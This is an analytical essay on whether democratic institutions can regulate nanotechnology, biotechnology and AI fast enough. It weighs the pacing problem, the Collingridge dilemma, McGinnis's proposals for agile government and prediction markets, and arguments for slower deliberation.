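# Can democratic policy keep pace with nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI?

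## Three technologies and the path from a discovery to a law

Nanotechnology, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) have developed quickly over the past few decades, and governments have found them awkward to regulate. Democracies regulate through legislatures, agencies and courts, which all take time, and people have worried for at least forty years that they take too long. In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment, then the US Congress's own body for studying technology, warned that technological change was "now outpacing the legal structure that governs the system". Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) took up the same complaint in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, under its current name, the pacing problem. Judging the complaint requires knowing roughly what the technologies are and what a government has to do before a laboratory discovery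 leads to an enforced rule.

### The technologies

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. At this scale a familiar substance can behave in unfamiliar ways, partly because much more of it is surface. Manufacturers already use such nanomaterials in sunscreens with titanium dioxide particles fine enough to look transparent, fabrics with silver particles that kill bacteria, and plastics stiffened with carbon nanotubes. These materials raise a question familiar to chemical regulators: whether the particles harm the people who make, wear or breathe them. Molecular manufacturing is a different idea, proposed in the 1980s by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, in which molecule-sized machines would build products by placing molecules precisely. Nobody has built such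 a machine, but much of the early alarm about nanotechnology concerned this proposal, including the fear of machines that copy themselves without limit. An argument that treats nanomaterials and molecular manufacturing as one technology will misjudge both how fast nanotechnology is developing and how dangerous it is.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026), which the US Congress created in 2021, defines biotechnology as the design and engineering of biological systems. Much of the modern field depends on reading, writing and editing DNA, the molecule that carries a cell's instructions. Reading, or sequencing, one human genome cost hundreds of millions of dollars in the early 2000s and costs less than $1,000 today. Synthesizers that cost tens of thousands of dollars can write DNA by printing strands to order. Editing means changing chosen genes in a living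 organism. Older genetic engineering often moved genes from one species into another, while gene editing can modify specific genes without bringing in foreign ones, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains for plants. The commission wants the United States to beat China in biotechnology, so its forecasts call for some caution, but it acknowledges that biology is still too complex to be fully engineerable.

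AI is software that performs tasks that used to need human thought. Older systems mostly did one job each, such as flagging suspicious card payments. A general-purpose model is one large program, trained on enormous quantities of text, images and computer code, that can draft a contract, translate a letter or write software. Frontier AI usually means the most capable of these models at any given time. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and set to work on a task that takes many steps. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that AI is economically new because it can take part in preparing, executing, monitoring and verifying economic action, as well as raising productivity. Most law assumes that a person or a firm took the action, so agents, unlike spreadsheets, raise the question of who acted. Companies have also begun to put general models into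 robots, although *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) describes most of those systems as still at the research, pilot or early commercial stage.

### Why one technology touches many laws

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it keeps improving, finds uses across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI meets all three criteria. One further invention, in biology, is AlphaFold, an AI system that Google DeepMind released in 2021. It predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and most medicines work by fitting such a shape.

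The evidence for nanotechnology comes from patents. The OECD (2009), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, found nanotechnology patents across a broad range of fields, with most of them in nanoelectronics and nanomaterials. *Nanotechnology and the Emergence of a General Purpose Technology* (Graham and Iacopetta, 2014) tested patents from 1975 to 2006 and found both wide adoption and follow-on invention. But patents record inventions whether or not anyone buys them, so these results concern the spread of ideas more than the spread of products. The case for biotechnology relies on forecasts. NSCEB cites an estimate that more than a third of manufacturing industries will use biological production extensively by the end of the decade.

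Governments assign farming, medicines and defence to separate ministries, each with its own statutes, but a general-purpose technology can fall under several of them at once. In the United States, a gene-edited plant can concern the Department of Agriculture, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Congressional Research Service's *Gene-Edited Plants* notes that the framework joining them relies on statutes older than gene editing. The framework is so intricate that a 2017 update, described on the EPA's website, included diagrams, worked case studies and a table of which agency handles what. NSCEB calls the American approach to biotechnology piecemeal and uncoordinated. Its own recommendations begin with a new coordinating office and assign tasks to the departments of Energy, Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security, Interior and State, among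 others.

AI spreads in the same way. The same model falls under employment law when it screens job applicants and under medical device law when it reads X-rays. Liu adds a problem that is more acute for AI than for older machinery. The company that controls a model may be far from the factory or warehouse where people lose work and accidents happen, so a regulator who watches only the workplace will miss that company.

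All this means more officials have to notice a change, learn about it and agree on what to do. It also means some existing law usually applies to a new technology from the start, as employment law and medical-device law do to AI. The three technologies also don't need the same treatment. The OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) warns against a single approach because advanced nanomaterials, digital platforms and synthetic biology differ in their risks, in how close they are to market and in how much they worry the public.

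### From discovery to enforced rule

The government first has to notice that something has changed. Liu's example is a warehouse in which robots take over the carrying while people go on picking and packing. Employment statistics miss this change because every worker still has a job. Counts of robots do not help much either. Factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but that figure does not show which tasks the robots took over. Governments lose time at this step when they collect data rarely, publish it late or count the wrong thing.

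Next, officials have to understand the technology, and they cannot always do so quickly because the research may not exist. In the early American lawsuits over silicone breast implants, judges and juries had to rule on the safety of the devices before scientists had produced adequate data. Marchant and colleagues, who generally want faster law, judged in 2011 that it was probably too early to regulate nanotechnology because its direction, its risks and even its definition were so uncertain. Once the research exists, it still has to reach legislators. NSCEB recommends better scientific advice for Congress and more specialists in the agencies, which suggests that it thinks both are lacking.

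Legislators who understand the facts may still want different things. Some statutes survive even though everyone agrees they are outdated, because no majority agrees on a replacement. Others remain because legislators have not turned their attention to them. The political scientist John Kingdon described "windows" in which circumstances push an issue to the top of the agenda, and it often takes a disaster to open one. Not all of this time is wasted, because people with opposed interests get a hearing at this stage.

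The next step is to pass a bill. In the United States, both chambers of Congress must pass the same text and the president must sign it, unless Congress overrides a veto. In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the member governments normally have to agree on it. A legislature can deal with only a small share of the problems before it in any session, so a bill may spend much of its time waiting.

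Most statutes on technology leave the detail to agencies. An American agency typically publishes a draft rule, invites public comments, considers them, issues a final rule and often defends it in court. Over the decades, Congress and the courts have required agencies to do more analysis during this process. Critics say rulemaking has become slow and rigid as a result, which they call ossification. Marchant and colleagues treat ossification as a major cause of delay, but concede that researchers dispute parts of this account, including how far it has gone and why.

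After a law is passed, there can be a further delay before anyone has to obey it. Under 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Enforcement through the courts takes longer still. In 2001, the appeals court in the American antitrust case against Microsoft was judging conduct that was six years old, and it observed that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

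The last step is revision, which legislators often forget to plan for. When the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it set increasingly strict requirements for states that missed the existing ozone limit of 0.12 parts per million, averaged over one hour. The act also required the EPA to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the EPA changed both the limit and how it was measured. The requirements Congress had written around the old limit no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

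Real cases do not always follow this order. A court may rule before a legislature acts, an agency may extend an old statute to cover a new product, and companies may adopt voluntary codes (a form of soft law, which sets expectations that a state cannot directly enforce) while a bill is still in committee.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the laws and oversight meant to govern it. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, his own chapter of the 2011 book, describes two consequences: old rules that no longer fit, and new problems that no rule covers. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he says that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". *An Instrument to Evaluate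 Governance Proposals* (2026) uses the term for a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up, which is a stronger claim because a gap can be temporary, deliberate or confined to one country. Marchant and the law professor John McGinnis both argue that the gap creates a need for more agile institutions. Estimates of how wide it is depend partly on measurements of how long it takes to make laws and rules.

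The Collingridge dilemma concerns knowledge as well as speed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set it out in 1980. His best-known formulation, quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), begins "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" and adds that once the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, cities and jobs had grown up around driving. *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses that at this later stage, people with an interest in the technology's survival organise politically to protect it.

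Writers often mention the two ideas together, but solving one problem may not solve the other. A parliament that could pass any law in a day could easily keep pace with the car, but in 1908 it still would not have known which laws to pass.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many people cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work, much of which is about remedies. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can discover and correct quickly and cheaply. He called the cost of applying a remedy the "control cost". Nuclear power and the space shuttle were among his cautionary examples, because large units, long lead times and heavy investment made errors slow and expensive to undo. Laws can be judged just as well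 by how quickly and cheaply people can discover and correct their mistakes.

### Three kinds of speed

"Too slow" can therefore mean several things. Action speed is how fast a government can adopt a rule, learning speed is how fast it can take in the relevant facts, and correction speed is how fast it can fix a rule that proves wrong.

An American food law shows how long a law can go uncorrected after regulators learn that its scientific basis is outdated. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. At the time, scientists thought carcinogens were rare and that a careful regulator could remove them from the diet entirely. They soon had reason to think that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that almost every additive and most natural foods contained traces of potential carcinogens. The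 FDA and the EPA tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts repeatedly refused to allow it, ruling that only Congress could change the law. Congress did not amend it until 1996, decades after the agencies had learned the relevant science.

Liu proposes three clocks to time some of this. The first runs until the effects of a technology become reliably visible, which is close to learning speed. The second runs from a verified warning to a substantive response, which is close to action speed. A change in an enforceable duty, a formal review, a funded programme or actual help counts as a substantive response, but a public statement or a preliminary consultation does not. The third measures how long support takes to reach the workers or regions affected. None of the clocks measures how long it takes to repair a bad rule, which was the part Collingridge cared about most.

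Each speed requires different evidence. The number of days between a bill's introduction and its passage measures only action speed, because a legislature can pass a law in a week without understanding it. Experiments in which researchers give technical facts to legislators or citizens provide evidence about learning speed. Evidence about correction speed comes mainly from histories, which show how many years a rule stayed in force after the people applying it knew it was wrong. A reform that improves only one speed does not always help, because a government that adopts rules faster but learns and corrects no faster than before will have more bad rules in force at any one time.

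## The argument that faster technology needs more agile government

Agile governance means policymaking that officials can revise quickly as evidence arrives. The argument for it has several authors, and none of them sets it out in quite this form:

1. Technological change is accelerating.
2. Some of the harms it could cause are irreversible, so a society cannot always rely on making mistakes and then correcting them.
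3. Countries and companies compete, so no country can escape the harms by abstaining from the technology.
4. Existing democratic institutions learn too slowly to see such harms coming.
5. Therefore democracies need institutions that learn and act faster.

Drexler gave an early version of the premise about competition. Marchant relies mainly on the premises that technology is accelerating and that institutions are slow. McGinnis accepts all four premises and has the most detailed proposals for new institutions. The computer scientist Bill Joy agreed that technology is accelerating and could do irreversible harm, but he concluded that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies.

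### Accelerating change

Marchant claims that emerging technologies develop "at an ever accelerating pace" while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down. The usual evidence for acceleration comes from computers. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. He expected computers to become about a million times more powerful over the following thirty years. That forecast fits a doubling every eighteen months, but doubling every two years would make computers only about 33,000 times more powerful over the same period.

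Transistor counts also don't measure social change. McGinnis connects the two in *Accelerating Democracy*, a 2013 magazine essay with the same title as his book, by arguing that fields which adopt computing, such as energy and biotechnology, then share its exponential progress. His evidence about daily life is weaker. In 2010 he wrote that a shopper would find whole new product lines every two years, whereas a shopper between 1910 and 1920 would have noticed little difference. But mass-produced cars spread during that decade. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in his foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), thought the previous half century had changed life rather little. He argued that television had mattered less than radio or the telephone, and that aeroplanes had cut journeys from days to hours only after railways and cars had cut them from weeks to days.

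Minsky expected the real acceleration to come from nanotechnology, but so far it has not. Drexler predicted "swift and dramatic" progress once biochemists could design molecular machines. He described one obstacle as the inability to predict how a long protein chain would fold. AlphaFold has since removed much of that obstacle, but nobody has built the machines yet.

AI, by contrast, has advanced faster than some forecasts. In *America's Bet on AI*, McGinnis (2025) expected AI agents to work competently on their own for several hours by 2026 or 2027, and for days or weeks by the end of the decade. He was probably too cautious, because by late 2026 agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Law & Liberty's *The Coming Acceleration* (2025) predicts a further jump if AI systems learn to improve themselves and developers overcome current limits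 in data and design.

The premise that technological change is accelerating is therefore much stronger for AI than for nanotechnology, but the argument may not need it. A legislature that takes ten years to respond will fall behind a technology that changes every five, even if the pace of change stays constant. If the pace increases, a reform that lets the legislature keep up now will not be enough later.

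### Irreversible harms

Democracies often regulate a technology only after it has hurt somebody, which works tolerably well when the damage is limited and repairable. McGinnis cites global warming as a case where this works badly. When people began using energy-intensive machines, few suspected they might warm the earth, and even in the 1930s a scientist who raised the possibility seemed eccentric. McGinnis considers global warming a slow-moving example and expects other technologies to leave less time to respond.

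The argument holds even if such a harm is unlikely. In *Comments on Draft 2013 Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs*, a submission to the White House budget office about how agencies regulate, McGinnis multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, so regulators can ignore an unlikely event with small effects but not an unlikely catastrophe. When nobody knows the probability, he follows the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner in using a range. Suppose an accident would cost $1 trillion, and estimates of its probability run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Reasonable spending to prevent it would then range from $10 million to $1 billion. Regulators can use a range that wide to identify spending that is far too low or far too high, but not to set a precise budget.

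McGinnis applies the same arithmetic to enormous benefits, which he calls Elysian. If there is a small chance that AI will help people avoid other disasters, or that medicine will extend lives indefinitely, then the expected loss from delay is also large. So the arithmetic favours caution less clearly than it first seems to.

Irreversibility is also a problem for McGinnis's own remedies, several of which rely on trial and error. An agency can test a safety rule on only some factories because a bad result does limited damage and the agency can drop the rule, but it cannot test the release of a self-replicating organism that way. For the worst harms, it has to rely on forecasting, and betting cannot reward a correct forecast of human extinction because no one would be alive to collect.

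### Competition and relinquishment

In his 1986 book, Drexler wrote that "the pressures of world competition are even now pushing us forward". He considered suppressing molecular technology but rejected the idea because a democracy that stopped on its own would leave the lead to others. He wanted democracies to stay ahead and use their lead to build defences.

Joy presented his rival conclusion in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, when he was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and because small groups might misuse them without large facilities. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of research. He conceded that the technologies would bring great benefits, and McGinnis thinks this concession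 makes his critique powerful.

McGinnis's reply is the fullest defence of the premise about competition. He argues that if the United States alone gave up AI, rogue states would have more reason to develop it. In his view, a treaty would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and worse ones, because a bomb requires substantial infrastructure while "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage". Joy had suggested that scientists take something like a Hippocratic oath. McGinnis answers that many scientists would reject Joy's forecasts and refuse to swear, that governments would not let their scientists honour the oath, and that industry would pay people to break it. He adds that even a scientist who wanted to comply could not tell which discoveries would eventually lead to dangerous AI.

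The garage is the part of McGinnis's argument that has aged worst. Developers now make the most capable models through very large computing runs on specialised hardware, and a large data centre is much easier to find than a garage, so verification no longer looks hopeless for the reason McGinnis gave. Some newer proposals take advantage of this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, describes a theory in which rival powers detect and deter each other's attempts to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), roughly as nuclear powers deter attack. *Keep The Future Human* would relinquish much less than Joy would. It accepts AI that works as a controllable tool and rules out only systems that are at once autonomous, general and highly capable. Neither proposal shows that a ban would hold, and a trained model is easy to copy.

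Even if no country can stop developing these technologies, it also does not follow that no country should regulate them. McGinnis argues against both prohibition and heavy regulation, yet a country can require safety tests, or make companies pay for the damage they cause, without leaving the race. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that if Congress does not act on AI, American states have both an opportunity and a moral duty to protect people. The journalist Robert Wright, in an interview with Lawfare, goes further and says that framing AI as a race with China is self-defeating. McGinnis has not moved in this direction, and in his 2025 essay he warns that China could replace the United States as the global superpower if it masters AI first.

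### Slow institutions

Marchant argues that legislatures are often gridlocked, agencies ossified and courts very slow, and he concludes that "business as usual will not suffice". All three problems are mainly failures to act quickly.

McGinnis is more concerned with how regulators learn. In his 2013 comments he imagines Congress telling the Federal Aviation Administration to impose safety requirements wherever the benefits exceed the costs. The agency has to estimate how many accidents a rule would prevent, whether higher fares would push travellers into cars, which are more dangerous, and whether the rule would discourage safer aircraft in the long run. It must invite public comment before issuing the rule, but most people have little incentive to respond, and companies with money at stake may fill the record with self-serving analysis. So the agency falls back on its own experts, whose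 job prospects and reputations depend partly on the industry they regulate.

These are good reasons to think that agencies learn badly, but they have little to do with the pace of technology. Most would apply equally to an agency that regulated bridges. To justify reform now, McGinnis must also claim that fast technology makes these old weaknesses more harmful by raising both the number of regulatory questions and the stakes. That seems plausible for AI, where the questions are multiplying. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a tracker that lists more than 150 federal AI bills from a single two-year Congress.

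The same premise can support restraint. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, urges policymakers not to "act first and ask questions later", because information technology and its market are so complex and change so fast. A government that learns slowly can do harm by acting in ignorance as well as by failing to act. If governments cannot learn faster, restraint may be the better response. The case for agile government therefore depends on whether the proposed methods of learning would work.

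### Separating predictions from preferences

McGinnis summed up his theory in the 2013 essay: "A society's capacity for learning must match its capacity for change." He wants governments to make better decisions as well as faster ones. In Law & Liberty's *Creating a More Decentralized and Market Driven Democracy*, an introduction to the paperback of his book, he writes that democracy needs to be right "more often and more quickly".

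McGinnis's main idea is to separate what people want from predictions about how to get it. Voters and their representatives would choose the goals, such as economic growth, cleaner air or better schools, and other mechanisms would estimate which policies were likely to achieve them. McGinnis calls this a consequentialist view of democracy. He regards information about policy as the "master public good" because governments cannot provide defence or pollution control well without it.

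According to McGinnis, American government has already tried once to keep up with faster change. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, industry changed faster than legislators could follow, so Congress set broad objectives and left the predictions to expert agencies. In 1980 Congress created an office to review regulations, and President Reagan then ordered it to approve only those whose benefits outweighed their costs. Later presidents kept the system with slight changes. McGinnis admires the design but thinks agencies have not been much better than Congress at gathering information. He wants them to rely less on their own experts and more on scattered sources of knowledge.

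Policy experiments are one such source. If nobody knows whether a rule improves worker safety, an agency could impose it on randomly chosen companies and compare their injuries with those at the rest. Random choice matters because companies that volunteer for a safety rule are probably safer already. McGinnis wanted the president to direct agencies to use such experiments in disputed cases, and he wanted a dedicated unit to push for them against bureaucratic inertia.

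Federalism produces rougher experiments. States and school districts already adopt different policies, and researchers can compare the results, although places that choose different policies usually differ in other ways too. McGinnis therefore asked federal regulators to consider what they might lose by overriding state rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a moratorium that, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, would have stopped states from enforcing virtually any AI regulation. Congress eventually removed it, and Republicans tried again that November. Such a moratorium would have eliminated most of the variation McGinnis wants to learn from. But an experiment in one state can endanger people in another. The American Mind's *A Conservative Approach to AGI* accepts states as laboratories for AI policy but calls for federal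 and international coordination on risks to human existence.

McGinnis puts the most faith in prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. For policy he proposes conditional markets. For example, a contract might pay $1 if the economy grows by more than 2 percent next year. One version counts only if Congress passes a certain bill, and another counts only if Congress rejects it. The organiser refunds all bets in the version that does not apply. If the contract costs 60 cents in the first version and 55 cents in the second, traders think the chance of such growth is five percentage points higher if the bill passes. The bill may not cause that difference, since Congress may be more likely to pass it when the economy is already improving. To give traders time, McGinnis would have Congress publish important bills online ten days before any vote.

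McGinnis anticipates the objection that a company could bet heavily to make a rule it dislikes look harmful, particularly in a market with few traders. He suggests subsidies to attract more traders and a ban on bets by parties with a direct interest, and he points out that agencies already listen to special interests who lose nothing if their predictions are wrong. Posner objected that the public has nothing to add to scientific forecasts. McGinnis replies that experts from different fields often disagree, as when the economist Julian Simon bet against the biologist Paul Ehrlich on commodity prices, and that a market helps show which experts to believe. Polo Alonso, who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics, doubts that many people will bet on anything less exciting than a presidential election. She also thinks markets remain unproven on questions without clearly defined options,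 which are common in technology policy.

In 2013 McGinnis complained that American law made useful policy markets impossible. That obstacle is now smaller. *Political Prediction Markets* (2026) recounts how the federal commodities regulator opposed trading on the 2024 elections but a federal court allowed it. Worldwide trading on prediction markets then grew from under $16 billion in 2024 to almost $64 billion in 2025, according to a podcast from Columbia Law School (2026). The law is still unsettled. The R Street Institute's *Prediction markets* describes a split among the federal courts, and in August 2026 an appeals court let Nevada apply its gambling laws to sports contracts. The growth in betting also does not show that anyone is using conditional markets to choose laws, or how well the markets forecast.

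McGinnis's simpler proposal for correcting rules faster is to write the correction into the rule. An agency could state in advance that a regulation will change if a particular technology arrives, so that it doesn't have to repeat the whole procedure and companies can plan ahead. This works for advances that officials can foresee, such as cheaper pollution controls, but it would not have helped with the car in 1908.

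### Using AI to assess the other technologies

McGinnis's most distinctive claim is that governments should speed up the development of AI to help them manage other technologies. He argued in 2010 that AI, unlike nanotechnology and biotechnology, could directly help governments understand the new facts that such technologies create. It can sort data, build models and find links between policies and consequences that people would miss. He compared it to a fire alarm, in that even a rough estimate of an overlooked danger would help people prepare.

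This plan would be reckless if AI were itself the greatest danger, so McGinnis also had to argue that it need not be. He thought people were wrong to imagine AI with human ambitions, because animals got their drive to put themselves first from evolution, and AI would not be a direct product of evolution. He could not entirely rule out malevolence, but he thought indifference to human welfare was the greater problem and that programmers could fix it. He proposed public funding for "friendly AI", meaning AI that would not harm people. Panels of scientists would choose the projects, as they do for American medical research, and the programme would start small.

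The argument's weak point is its proposed remedy, which is to use AI to make technical judgements easier for officials. Developers train modern models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot simply read a model's values from the billions of numbers inside it. An official who uses such a model to assess a new pathogen or a new AI system must first decide whether to trust the model, which is itself a technical judgement of this kind.

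AI also speeds up the technologies that governments would use it to assess. AlphaFold helps regulators, but perhaps helps drug designers more. Governments gain ground only if AI improves their understanding faster than it adds to what they need to understand. McGinnis mentions both effects but never compares their sizes.

His hope that AI will supply objective facts to democratic debate is defended by the economist Lionel Page (2026) in *AI and democracy*. Page suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' statements against the evidence and the politicians' own earlier statements, which currently takes time and expertise. But David Altman (2026) reports in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that political groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters, which he considers harmful to democracy.

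In recent years McGinnis has written less about helping government learn and more about limiting regulation. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress in 2023 for a new agency to regulate AI, McGinnis opposed the idea. According to the summary of his essay in Law & Liberty, licensing AI firms would leave Americans more vulnerable to problems that AI could help solve. *America's Bet on AI* praises the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, many of whose more than ninety actions are meant to remove regulatory obstacles. McGinnis now says that capital markets can supply all the money AI needs and that regulation is what holds it back. He does not mention friendly AI, prediction markets or randomised rules, and his latest book, *Why Democracy Needs the Rich* (2026), is about wealth and politics. A reader could accept everything he wrote in 2013 about learning and still reject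 the 2025 essay, because removing a rule is also a policy whose consequences somebody has to predict.

### Facts and values

*Achieving Democracy with Technological Change*, an otherwise friendly review of McGinnis's book in Law & Liberty, objects that many political disputes are not about predictions. Even if all of McGinnis's methods worked, they would only produce better predictions. He concentrates on what political scientists call valence issues, where nearly everyone wants the same thing. Nearly everyone wants both good schools and low taxes, for example, but the reviewer says that political fights happen exactly where two such goals conflict. The review also gives the example of environmental protection and economic growth.

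McGinnis replies that Republicans and Democrats already share important goals, including growth and better education, and that much of their disagreement is about which policies work. He also doesn't propose using markets or experiments to choose between values. In his 2013 comments, for example, he leaves the right amount of redistribution to people's preferences and uses forecasts only to estimate its cost. The reviewer grants that better information might reduce some conflicts, for example by showing how to improve schools at little expense, but insists that people will eventually have to make trade-offs.

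Each of them is right about a different kind of case. If an experiment shows that a $500 million safety rule saves nobody, almost everyone will drop it, whatever they think a life is worth. But if it shows that the rule saves fifty people, the rule costs $10 million per life saved, and no further experiment can show whether that is too much. The strength of McGinnis's reply therefore depends on how often governments face choices of the first kind. He gives examples of such choices but doesn't say how common they are.

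The objection is most serious for the decisions that motivate the whole argument. Even if regulators knew the exact probabilities that a technology would cause a catastrophe and that it would greatly lengthen human life, they would still have to decide how much risk of the first to accept for a chance of the second. McGinnis acknowledges that people are averse to risk, and that this might be a reason to count a catastrophe more heavily than an equally likely benefit. He calls that reasoning "too facile" for technologies that could prevent catastrophes, and he suggests that even a small chance of creating strong AI, meaning AI with general human abilities, might justify a large public programme despite the risks to humanity. That is a judgement about how much danger is acceptable, and under his own division of labour voters should make it.

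## The arguments for slow deliberation and for slowing the technology

McGinnis and other advocates of agile government take the speed of technology as given and ask institutions to match it. Some critics defend slow institutions, either because deliberation needs time or because old laws already cover most new problems. Others deny that technology has to set the pace, because people take years to adopt it and governments could slow it down.

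### What deliberation needs time for

Legislatures are slow partly by design. Alexander Hamilton, defending the draft US Constitution in 1788, wanted a single president because one person can act quickly, but he thought that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit". He wrote that party quarrels sometimes block good plans but also encourage careful thought and restrain the majority. Delay gives opponents time to find mistakes in a bill and gives people it would hurt time to organise. People who lose a vote after a proper hearing also have more reason to accept the result.

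In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the American political theorist William Scheuerman argued that liberal thinkers expected legislatures to make general rules for the future and executives to respond to events. He warned that if events come faster, more decisions look like emergencies, and legislators give executives more discretion to deal with them. Power can then shift to presidents and ministers without anyone deciding that it should.

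The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa made this worry part of a wider theory of social acceleration. Van Kersbergen's research proposal, *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, summarises the theory as a claim that technology, social change and the pace of life are speeding up. Jobs and family arrangements that once changed from one generation to the next now change within a lifetime. Rosa doubts that democracies can deliberate faster to match. Agreement takes longer to reach as people's lives and values diverge, so decisions shift to executives, courts and markets. Van Kersbergen describes a dilemma in which governments either bypass democratic procedures or solve problems too late, and he expects either course to leave voters more disillusioned. He concedes that the theory lacks causal and empirical precision, so the dilemma is still a hypothesis.

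Slow procedures can strengthen executives too. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson, who opposes most new regulation of technology, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that slow, rigid rulemaking pushes agencies towards guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to see and control. The time a bill spends waiting for a committee's attention adds no legitimacy and protects no minority. Even real safeguards can slow the repeal of a bad law as much as the passage of a new one. The case for deliberation therefore supports keeping hearings, debate and public comment, but not the time bills spend waiting for them.

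### General law and hasty rules

*Law Proofing the Future* argues mainly that most of the law a new technology needs already exists. Someone who carelessly injures another person must pay compensation under the law of negligence, and someone who lies to get money commits fraud. Neither rule names a specific technology, so both apply to a new device from the day it appears. Dickinson wants changes in the law to be "rare, modest, and general", with courts working out the details case by case.

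He gives several reasons to distrust rules written for one technology. Legislators often act out of fear. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and hearings in the US Senate frightened publishers into adopting a code that restricted comics for decades. Legislators also cannot gather the scattered, changing information they would need, so they commit to answers while the questions are still open. And large companies can afford to obey rules that small ones cannot. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, two small networks struggled to comply: Bluesky stopped operating there, and Mastodon said it did not have the means.

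Dickinson's history is selective. Many of his cases concern the censorship of print, where the feared harm was moral or political and the fear was exaggerated. A history that began with asbestos and leaded petrol would suggest that governments act too late. His worry about entrenchment is better founded, but bad early rules do not always last. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes American cities' early attempts to regulate electricity companies. Elected politicians held prices down to please voters, and the companies could not pay to improve their networks. State commissions then took over. But the companies had lobbied for the change, which supports Dickinson's suspicion that industries end up shaping the rules that govern them.

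The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses offers a more useful way to decide whether a technology needs a new rule. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she separates four problems: a technology may create a harm that no law addresses, leave people unsure how an existing law applies, make a law cover too much or too little, or make a law obsolete. Courts can often resolve uncertainty about how a law applies, but they are less able to fix a statute that covers too much or too little, and they cannot set up an inspection agency.

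People have been able to challenge AI companies under existing copyright law, but the litigation has taken years. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) counts 142 American copyright suits over generative AI. Butterick is not a neutral source, since he is a lawyer who brought the first of these suits and represents plaintiffs in eight. He learned in 2022 that companies had trained models on his work, and in September 2026 the US government was still filing arguments about whether such training is lawful.

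General law offers the least protection in the cases where the argument for agile policy is strongest. Negligence law mostly works after an injury, and the victim has to show who caused it and hope that whoever did can pay. That may be good enough for a faulty warehouse robot, but not for an engineered pathogen, because investigators might never trace its maker, who could not compensate the victims anyway.

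### The pace of adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the effects of AI depend less on what models can do than on how fast people put them to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they wrote that adoption lags decades behind invention in safety-critical work. One of their examples is a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

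Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply this view to more capable models. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years. If they are right, legislators have more time than the release dates of new models suggest. They still call for serious institutional reform, and ask whether drug testing could itself become faster, perhaps with more testing in computer simulations, so they partly agree with McGinnis.

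Some adoption is already fast. Van Kersbergen notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A hospital has to train staff and check results before it relies on a model, while a scammer can start by opening a web page. Institutional requirements therefore probably delay many of the benefits of AI more than they delay misuse.

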